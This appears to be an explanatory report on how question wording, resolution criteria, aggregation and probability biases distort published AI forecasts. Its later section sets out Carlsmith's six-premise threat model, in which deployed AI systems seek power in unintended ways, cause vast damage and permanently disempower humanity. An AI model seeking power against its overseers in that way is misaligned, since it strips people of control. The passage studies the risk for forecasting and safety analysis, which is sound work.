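# How question breadth and outcome magnitude distort aggregated AI forecasts

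## Forecast questions, resolution criteria and aggregates

Researchers, economists, hobbyists and traders make numerical forecasts of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how it will affect human life. Most readers see these forecasts as a single figure, the average or median of many people's probabilities or dates. That figure depends on what the forecasters know, but also on how broad a range of outcomes the question counts as "yes" and how much would be at stake if the event happened. Either the breadth or the stakes can move the published figure away from what readers want to know.

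Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts on public questions, has two questions about the arrival of general AI whose titles differ by one word. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system, the other about the first "general" one. In 2026 Metaculus showed a median date of September 2027 for the weak version, from about 1,800 forecasters, and of November 2030 for the other, from about 1,900. More possible systems would qualify as weakly general, so the first of them should arrive sooner, and the three-year gap need not reflect a mistake by any forecaster. A newspaper that reported either date as "when forecasters expect AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) would omit the definition on which the date depends.

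### What counts as yes

In this report, an *event* is a set of possible futures. A forecast question defines such a set through its *resolution criteria*, the written rules that determine whether the question resolves as yes or no. Most readers see only the title, which can give an inaccurate idea of those rules.

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. These problems are seven famous open problems in mathematics that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, offering $1 million for each. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the round included 277 experts, 1,022 members of the public and 58 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

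Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and coauthor of the panel's research, explains his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He starts with the resolution criteria. AI "substantially assists" if five specialists would agree that its part of the solution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. A problem counts as "solved" once the Clay Institute says it is, which happens only after a qualifying outlet has published the proof, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. (For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem on the list with a prize decision, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication.) To meet the 2027 deadline, somebody would have had to propose a solution before the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030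 and 80% for 2040.

In the autumn of 2026 AI solved two of the problems. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that mathematicians at OpenAI announced on 8 September that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) also credited it to AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, welcomes the news of a formally verified Riemann proof and defends the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process". Even a paper published in a suitable journal on the day of the September announcement would not be two years old until September 2028. So on Mayland's reading of the rules, the 2027 question is on course to resolve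 no and his 2% forecast to score almost perfectly, although AI has already done what most people would take the question to be about.

The *target event* is what most people would take the question to be about. The *resolving event* is whatever would settle the question as yes. Here the target event has happened, but the resolving event is still years off. Within one question, the resolving event can also be stricter than the target event in some ways and looser in others. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours finds both problems in the Metaculus definition of general AI. The definition involves robotics, which currently lags, so an AI could do remote office work or help with research and still not qualify. Yet it requires neither long-horizon agency (pursuing a goal through many steps over a long time) nor new scientific insight, so an AI could qualify and still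 be useless for most remote jobs.

*Breadth* is how large a set of possible futures counts as yes under the resolution criteria. Adding a requirement can only shrink the set and adding an alternative can only enlarge it, but two questions on the same subject may each include futures that the other excludes. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. It is stricter than LEAP about the AI's share of the work but more lenient about the standing of the proof, since it mentions neither a two-year wait nor a verdict from Clay. Its 17 forecasters put 26.5% on a date before 2030, while the LEAP experts' median for 2030 was 20.4%, so the question that sounds narrower received the higher forecast. The six-point gap means little, because it compares 17 volunteers with a panel of hundreds who answered at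 a different time. It is also logically consistent, because neither set of futures contains the other. Another Metaculus question, isinlor's *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020), depends much less on timing. It asks whether AI will solve the next problem to be solved, and the forecast in November 2025 was 38%.

Breadth is different from vagueness, which is doubt about where the edge of the set lies. Whether 10,000 agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians were "operating independently" would be vague however broad or narrow the rest of the question was. niplav (2024), in *Forecasters*, conflates the two when describing the question-writer's dilemma. In that account, forecasters leave if a question is too broad, because they do not want to guess at the whims of whoever resolves it, but a question that is too narrow misses what the writer cares about. The complaint about whims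 is about vagueness, and a very broad question need not be vague. "Will any AI system score above 50% on any of these forty tests?" is very broad but leaves the resolver little room for judgement.

*Outcome magnitude* is how much would be at stake, for good or ill, if the event happened. The writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale measures something close to this, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's level in 2040 would be 8, a 24% chance that it would be 9 and an 11% chance that it would be 10. The same beliefs can be reported as a 70% chance of level 8 or higher, a 35% chance of level 9 or higher, or an 11% chance of level 10. Each step up makes the outcome larger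 and the event narrower, which is one reason the effects of breadth and magnitude are hard to separate in real forecasts.

### Probabilities and how to grade them

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) for how likely the forecaster thinks a yes is. One outcome cannot refute it: if an event that somebody put at 20% happens, that is what ought to happen one time in five. Grading has to work some other way, and the commonest tool is the *Brier score*, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

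Brier score = (p − o)²

p is the forecast and o is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. Mayland's forecast for 2030 is 40%, and the panel's rounds to 20%. If the question resolves yes, Mayland scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 and the panel (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it resolves no, Mayland scores 0.16 and the panel 0.04.

The square is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a yes is q but reports p. The score to expect is

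q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the part that depends on p vanishes only when p equals q. Honesty gets the best expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature *strictly proper*. Metaculus offers some benchmarks: an all-knowing forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

The other part, q(1 − q), is outside the forecaster's control. It is 0.25 for an event with an even chance and about 0.02 for one with a 2% chance, so a good score depends partly on the questions. If only one in fifty very narrow questions will resolve yes, a forecaster who knows little about AI can score about 0.02 by answering 2% to all of them, while a superb forecaster whose questions are all toss-ups will score about 0.25.

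*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Assessing calibration requires a long track record. If the true frequency is 70%, around eighty independent questions must resolve before the observed rate is two standard errors above 60%. Metaculus's review of its own AI forecasts covered only 64 resolved yes-or-no questions across all probability levels. Calibration is measured against resolving events, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still mislead anyone who takes the forecasts to be about the target events.

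### From many forecasts to one

An *aggregate* is one forecast computed from many. For forecasts p₁, p₂, …, pₙ the usual choices are these:

- Mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- Median: the middle value once the forecasts stand in order of size, or the midpoint of the middle two if n is even.
- Geometric mean of odds: turn each forecast into odds, oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ); take O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n); turn the result back into a probability, O / (1 + O).

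For forecasts of 1%, 1% and 60%, the mean is 20.7%, the median is 1% and the geometric mean of odds gives 5.1%, so it helps to know which method produced a headline figure. Metaculus publishes a median that accounts for when people made their forecasts. LEAP's reports give medians for some questions and means for others.

Forecasts come from several kinds of source. An expert survey gives many specialists the same questionnaire, usually with no reward for accuracy. A forecasting platform such as Metaculus lets anyone forecast and revise, publishes a running aggregate, and scores people as questions resolve. A tournament ranks entrants on a fixed list of questions. The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave the name to the most accurate 2%. An expert panel surveys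 the same specialists repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who answer every month. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if the event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 16 cents implies a probability of about 16%. These sources attract different people and reward them differently, so a gap between two published numbers may have nothing to do with the wording of the questions.

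### What "distortion" can mean

When two forecasts on what looks like one subject disagree, the simplest explanation is that they concern different events. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* stood at 58% in early 2025, with 182 forecasters. In the spring of 2026, according to the market-analysis vendor Octagon AI, a prediction market put the probability that the Clay Institute would award its next prize before 2028 at 16%. The comparison is rough because the crowds and dates differ, but an award should have a much lower probability than a solution because it also requires publication, acceptance and a two-year wait. By December 2026 AI had produced the solutions, but these requirements made an award before 2028 almost impossible. Neither figure needs correcting, and their average would not be a forecast of either event.

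A judgement error occurs when people understand the question but misestimate the probability. If one person gave 58% to the award and 16% to the solution, they would be making such an error whatever happened later, because the award cannot come without the solution. Errors can also be subtler, for instance if the size of an outcome influences people's estimate of its probability. Comparing headline figures from two crowds can almost never establish a judgement error. That requires forecasts from the same people, or from groups an experimenter has randomly assigned, about events whose logical relation is beyond dispute.

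Readers can also mistake a sound forecast of one event for a forecast of another. The LEAP median of about 20% for 2030 looks like the chance that AI would solve a great problem within five years, but Mayland suspected that Clay's rules might be lowering the panel's numbers, and thought that this "could be fair". The Forecasting Research Institute itself reworded its account of a LEAP question that had asked panelists to predict other people's verdicts, after the blogger titotal pointed out that the text misdescribed the answers; the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* notes the change. Forecasters can misread questions too. With a badly defined question, Mayland warns, you might get "100 people forecasting 100 different questions", and in the aggregate their different readings look like disagreement about AI.

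The following sections treat these three problems separately because fixing one does not fix the others. For example, training forecasters will not help a reader who never saw the resolution criteria, and a more careful headline will not correct a set of probabilities that is mathematically inconsistent.

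## How breadth changes a probability, and how people misjudge it

If every future that counts as yes on one question also counts as yes on a second, broader question, the broader event is at least as probable as the narrower one. This *extension rule* holds whatever anyone believes about AI and however the events depend on one another. For example, the award of a Millennium Prize can't be more probable than a solution to one of the prize problems. How much more probable the broader event is depends on how its parts are related.

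### The arithmetic of "and" and "or"

A *conjunctive event* needs several things all to happen. Its probability follows from the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

"P(A₂ given A₁)" means the probability of A₂ within the futures where A₁ happens. No factor can exceed 1, so adding a requirement cannot raise the product. Some writers present the case for AI risk as an argument with six premises. If each premise in such an argument has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

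A *disjunctive event* happens if any one of several things happens. The easiest way to its probability is through the opposite:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(none)

If the routes are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chances of the others, P(none) is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). With five independent routes at 4% each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. Adding the five figures gives 20%, which is a little too high because it double-counts futures in which two of the routes happen.

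Often people have a figure for each part but no idea how the parts depend on each other. Then only limits follow:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

the largest pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

If each of the six premises individually has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the premises are always either all true or all false. It can be 0% because the six 20% chances of failure add up to 120%, which is enough for at least one premise to fail in every possible future. The chance that at least one of the five routes occurs is between 4% and 20%.

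Most real cases lie between these extremes, because some shared cause helps or hurts all the parts at once. Suppose one coin toss decides whether all the premises have a 95% chance each or a 65% chance each. Each premise still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true rises to 41%. For the routes, suppose there is a 10% chance that they all have a 31% probability each, and that otherwise they each have 1%. Each route still has a 4% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to 13%.

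| How the parts depend on each other | All of six, each 80% | At least one of five, each 4% |
|---|---|---|
| They avoid each other as far as possible | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 26% | 18.5% |
| Shared cause, as in the text | 41% | 13% |
| They happen together or not at all | 80% | 4% |

Positive correlation raises the probability of a conjunction and lowers that of a disjunction. The average number of routes that happen is 0.2 in every row, but when routes tend to happen together, the chance that at least one happens is lower. Someone who multiplies stand-alone figures for each part has assumed independence, perhaps without noticing. If the parts share causes, the result will be too low for a chain of premises and too high for a list of routes.

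"All six premises hold" is the exact opposite of "at least one premise fails", so overestimating the probability of the first is the same mistake as underestimating the probability of the second. A question-writer can turn either question into the other by swapping yes and no.

### Overrated conjunctions, underrated disjunctions

In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a compound of several such events. Their choices fitted the hypothesis that people judge the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probabilities of its components. People therefore overestimate the probability that all the events will happen (a conjunction), which is lower than that of each component, and underestimate the probability that at least one will happen (a disjunction), which is higher.

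Someone whose estimate stays too close to the probability of a single event can choose the worse bet. Suppose a person draws seven marbles from a bag, putting each one back before the next draw. If 90% of the marbles are red, the probability that all seven draws are red is 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss, but a person whose estimate stays near 90% will prefer it to the coin. If only 10% are red, the probability of drawing red at least once is 52%, and a person whose estimate stays near 10% will choose the coin instead.

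Some people even judge "A or B" less likely than A alone. Carlson and Yates found this to be very common in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*. The errors looked more like the result of averaging the two likelihoods, and participants were not reading "or" as "one but not both". People also make the opposite error and overestimate the probability of "A and B". In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) gave people more experience of the component events. Their participants' estimates then tracked the true conjunctive probabilities more closely, but were just as inflated.

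The best-known experiments are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a single, outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85%, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts in a direct comparison is called the *conjunction fallacy*. Among 103 practising physicians who ranked patients' possible symptoms by probability, the average rate of the fallacy was 91%.

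Added detail has this effect only when it fits, either because it matches a stereotype or because it supplies a cause. When the researchers cut the description and called Linda just a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the probabilities correctly. Asked about a randomly chosen man, 58% of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the rate was 29%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it easier to assess how well something matches a type or how strongly a cause leads to an effect, and that this assessment replaces or distorts their judgment of probability.

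People can judge an event to be more likely when a question adds a cause, even though the added cause makes the event narrower. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in 1983, showing each student one version of a question. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a California earthquake that causes such a flood. That July the two researchers put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a geometric mean of 0.14% for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group gave 0.47%, more than three times as much, for a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The estimates for a 30% drop in American oil consumption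 were 0.22% when the question gave no cause and 0.36% when it included a dramatic rise in oil prices.

No analyst contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that, with this design, readers of the short version could not have taken it to mean "suspension but no invasion", because nobody had mentioned an invasion. The design does not rule out another explanation, though. An analyst who had not thought of Poland might reasonably have given a higher estimate after the longer version mentioned it. In that case the error is more that 0.14% was too low than that 0.47% was too high. Tversky and Kahneman's account allows for both kinds of error, and their data cannot separate them. The distinction hardly matters to readers of aggregates, because two panels can publish figures in an impossible order even when every panelist is consistent.

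### Whether the wording is to blame

Critics have objected that the participants answered a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask. If so, the conjunction fallacy comes from misreading the question rather than misjudging probabilities.

Many people still judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts when the question is changed to address two possible misreadings. The first is that "Linda is a bank teller", set beside the alternative, may seem to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had 119 new students rate each statement on a scale instead of choosing between them, which gave no reason for that reading, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. When the statement said "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still rated the conjunction higher. The second is that people may take "probability" to mean something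 like plausibility, as in everyday speech. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman dropped the word and offered students $25 if the sequence they picked came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of the students who played for real money, 65% bet on green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can never win when the shorter one loses.

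Tversky and Kahneman left open whether one of their earlier results showed a fallacy or a misunderstanding. Most respondents had said that a description was more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher. This is impossible if "teacher" includes physical education teachers, but respondents may have used the word in a narrower sense that excludes them. The same doubt arises when a forecast question has an everyday word such as "solve" in its title.

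A stronger reply is that the error depends on the question's format. When students were asked what percentage of surveyed men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second a higher figure. When the question was "how many of the 100 participants", only 25% did, and the rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many were over 55. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the fallacy came largely from ambiguous words, including "and". He tested the claim with Kahneman, who disagreed, and Barbara Mellers, who acted as referee, and their results were mixed. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people, each of whom estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was 9.9 for bank tellers and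 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists. It was 19.6 for the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which should remove the ambiguity. But the effect did not appear for a second character, the bohemian dropout James, for whom the averages were 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists.

The ambiguity of "and" therefore does not explain the errors in the Linda problem, but not every conjunction produces so many errors. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) reports that the fallacy occurs in 80% or more of judgements for some events and very rarely for others. Tversky and Kahneman designed their items to produce errors and warned against using them to estimate how common errors are. A forecast on a narrow, detailed question may be too high, but there is no standard discount to apply.

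Costello and Watts also defend a different explanation, in which people follow the rules of probability but random noise affects their estimates. In the simplest version, someone estimates a probability by recalling cases and misreads each case with a small probability d. A true probability P then produces an average estimate of (1 − 2d)P + d. With d at 5%, the average estimate is 8.6% for a 4% event and 21.6% for an 18.5% event. Both estimates are too high, but the rarer event's is inflated by a larger factor, so the two move closer together. Noise can reverse their order for one person, but the average over a large group stays in the right order unless estimates of compound events are noisier than estimates of simple ones. The Istanbul averages were reversed, so explaining them requires either that extra noise or a different explanation.

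### Support theory and unpacking

The earthquake and the invasion worked partly as reminders. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account around that idea, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. For a hypothesis H against an alternative A, the judged probability is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s, the *support*, is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. The theory's main assumption concerns *unpacking*, which means naming the separate ways in which a broad event could come about. If H consists of H₁ and H₂, which exclude each other, then

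s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

The first inequality compares leaving the parts unnamed with naming them. The second compares judging the named parts together with judging each separately.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky tested the first one in 1997 with a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. Another group judged the probability of "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", which describes the same outcomes, and gave a higher median. The formula produces this difference if people forget about hung juries until the question mentions them. If the support is 5 for guilty, 4 for not guilty and 1 for a hung jury, people who forget arrive at 4/(4 + 5), or 44%. Once reminded, they arrive at 5/(5 + 5), or 50%. Even someone who had not forgotten might give a hung jury more weight after reading it in the question.

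A question can also unpack the alternative, which lowers the judged probability of H. If a question about an AI milestone lists the obstacles that might prevent it, the forecast should fall. When forecasters judge each of several rival outcomes separately, the probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Suppose three companies are racing to a milestone and each has a support of 1. If forecasters give "one of the other two" a support of only 1.5 instead of 2, each company gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the three forecasts total 120%.

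Unpacking can also lower a probability estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, divided 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States into five groups. One item described Sarah, an energetic eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hates some types of pets. Some students instead read a version with a typical example, "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others read one with an atypical example, "horses or some other types of pets". All three descriptions cover the same pets. Across all items, the average estimate was 56.2 with no example, 57.3 with a typical one and 44.6 with an atypical one. The other two groups learned the examples from a word list before judging the plain description, and their averages were about 55. An atypical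 example therefore lowered the estimate only when it appeared in the description, not when students merely had it in memory.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern, in which typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less probable than death from "a disease". On this account, readers think mainly of the listed examples instead of the stronger ones they would have thought of unprompted. If the examples are unusual but well supported, the judged probability goes up. Support theory in its original form cannot explain a decrease, because support can only accumulate. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people add when they think in frequencies or reasons and average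 when they think in resemblances, which would also explain why "A or B" is sometimes judged less probable than A.

The variety of the examples matters as well as their strength. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai compared lists of similar and varied examples in four experiments with 1,115 participants, reported in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. In one item, an Italian businessman was travelling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the similar version and to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" in the varied one. Participants gave the varied lists higher probabilities overall. A question-writer who illustrates a broad AI question with three kinds of chatbot may therefore get a lower forecast than one who names a chatbot, a robot and a trading system, even if the resolution criteria are identical.

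### Partition dependence

When a question offers a set of answer categories, people tend to shift their probabilities towards an even split over those categories. This is called *partition dependence*. Fox and Rottenstreich demonstrated it in 2003, and Ding and Feldman reported the original figures and repeated most of the studies in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025). For example, "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" and "the hottest day next week will be Sunday" describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (it will or it won't) and the second suggests seven. Across three items of this kind, 49% of the people who read the wording that suggested more possibilities gave exactly the even-split answer, such as 1/7, compared with 19% of those who read the two-possibility wording.

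The many-way wording can also raise people's estimates, so caution alone does not explain its effect. Fox and Rottenstreich asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week will fall on a weekday, for which an even split across the seven days gives 71%. The many-way group averaged 72% and the two-way group 61%. The effect also persisted when people had some relevant knowledge. For a job applicant whose letter of recommendation they had read, the median was 40% with the two-way wording and 23% with the many-way wording. In a last study, people could take $10 for certain or a bet that paid $50 if a named stock beat the other 29 in the Dow Jones index. The bet was chosen by 23% of people when the wording suggested two possibilities and by 11% when it suggested thirty.

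Ding and Feldman tested 603 American participants and found the effect again in the items about the hottest day, a sports league, the weekday and the job applicant, though it was weaker than in 2003. They found no consistent support for it in the two items about stocks, one of which was the bet. Partition dependence is therefore better supported for stated probabilities than for choices between a sure sum and a gamble.

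Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, propose that people start from equal probabilities for all the listed categories and then adjust too little for what they know. The model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines the two ingredients in a weighted sum. For an event that takes up k of n categories it can be written as

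judged P = λ × (k/n) + (1 − λ) × S

where S is the probability that the person's evidence supports and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the even split. Take a forecaster whose evidence supports a 10% chance that some AI milestone arrives before 2030, and let λ be 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the options are "before 2030" and "later or never", the answer is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. If the form divides "later or never" into four periods, n is 5 and the answer drops to 13%. If it also splits the time before 2030 into three separate years, the event takes up three of seven categories and the answer returns to 20%. The forecaster has learned nothing in between. With three scenarios, as in one LEAP question about the pace of AI progress, the pull is towards a third each.

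This bias is zero when S equals k/n, and it is largest for events that are very unlikely but have their own category. Averaging over many forecasters does not remove it, because the form biases them all in the same direction.

### Detail, omission and cancellation

These results imply two opposite errors in forecasting. Adding a plausible cause or a vivid sequence of steps to a narrow question can raise the forecast, even though it leaves fewer ways for the answer to be yes. Forecasters also underestimate the probability of a broad question when they fail to think of some of the ways the answer could be yes. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who judge by building scenarios think an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, is more likely than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing.

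The two errors can meet in one broad forecast. Let a broad event consist of routes that exclude each other, and let c be the share of its true probability that belongs to the routes a forecaster thinks of. If the forecaster overrates each of those routes by a factor r and adds them up, then

judged total = r × c × true total

and the errors cancel when r × c = 1. Suppose there are five such routes at 4% each, so that the true total is 20%. A forecaster who thinks of only two, and puts each at 10%, also reaches 20%.

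The agreement disappears if the question describes the event more fully by listing all five routes and the forecaster gives each 10%, because the total then rises to 50%. The errors also don't cancel on a narrow question about one of the routes, where the forecaster still says 10% instead of 4%. The broad event is five times as likely as that route, but forecasts of 20% and 10% make it look only twice as likely.

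In the noise model, biases also cancel in the addition rule, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). If the same noise affects all four estimates, it shifts both sides by the same amount on average, so the equation still holds even though every estimate is biased. A panel's answers could therefore pass this consistency check even if its estimate of P(A and B) was far too high.

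## AI risk as a chain of premises or a list of routes

Forecasters have no past cases from which to estimate how likely AI is to end human control of the world. One method is to split the outcome into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. The best-known attempt is by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems that people no longer control permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

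1. *Feasibility, 65%.* It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that also make plans and understand what they could do with more power.
2. *Incentives, 80%.* People have strong incentives to build such systems.
3. *Difficulty, 40%.* Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
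4. *Damage, 65%.* Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. *Disempowerment, 40%.* This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe, 95%.* The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how well civilisation's future could realistically go.

The product is 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that don't satisfy one of the premises. For anyone who takes feasibility for granted, the first factor is 1 and the product rises to 7.9%.

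Modest changes to the premises' probabilities make a large difference to their product. If each of the first five were ten percentage points higher, the product would be 12%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8%. When Carlsmith used low-end and high-end probabilities, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no reasons and no new figures for the premises. One possible reason appears in his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a review by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Carlsmith mentions thinking about a new figure for disempowerment, because worlds with a trillion dollars of AI damage and worlds where humans lose all power may overlap more than the report assumed. But if the other premises stayed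 the same, that figure would have to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the product to 10%.

### Other people's answers to the same premises

Twelve reviewers of the report gave overall probabilities from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and the middle two answers were 2% and 3.5%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters for the probability of each premise, and Carlsmith published a summary of the results. The table shows their aggregate answers, in percentages, beside those of Carlsmith and four reviewers. The "product" column is the probabilities of the six premises multiplied together.

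| | Feasibility | Incentives | Difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |
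| Superforecasters (2023) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises, which describe the dangerous situation, a combined probability of 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave the last three only 0.5%, against his 25%. The totals, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, don't show that the two sides disagreed in opposite directions. Carlsmith offered the numbers partly to make this kind of disagreement easier to find, but he changed little in response to it, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, they had little track record on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried.

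Most reviewers' overall answers are the product of their probabilities for the premises, so they are not an independent check on those premises. But Kokotajlo's overall answer is 21 points higher than his product, and in his review he raised both the worry that long chains push estimates down and the case for deferring a little to pessimists.

The superforecasters' overall answer is about five times the product of their probabilities for the individual premises. Other routes to catastrophe cannot explain the gap, because the forecasters were asked for the probability that all the premises are true. Part of the gap may come from aggregation, since multiplying averaged probabilities is not the same as averaging each person's product (a later section works through the difference). Some forecasters may also have been reluctant to give an overall probability below 1%, or have given individual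 premises too low a probability. Separating these explanations would require comparing each forecaster's product with that person's overall answer.

The same superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200. Together these figures imply a 2.4% chance that both happen. That is consistent with the 1% estimate, because the catastrophe question allows 130 more years and doesn't require Carlsmith's six premises.

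### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the objection with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver named six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at no more than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

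Later probabilities have to be conditional on the earlier stages having gone well. If Trump has passed four stages, he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver thought. Forecasters know this rule, but they find it hard to imagine how much a series of surprises would change their minds.

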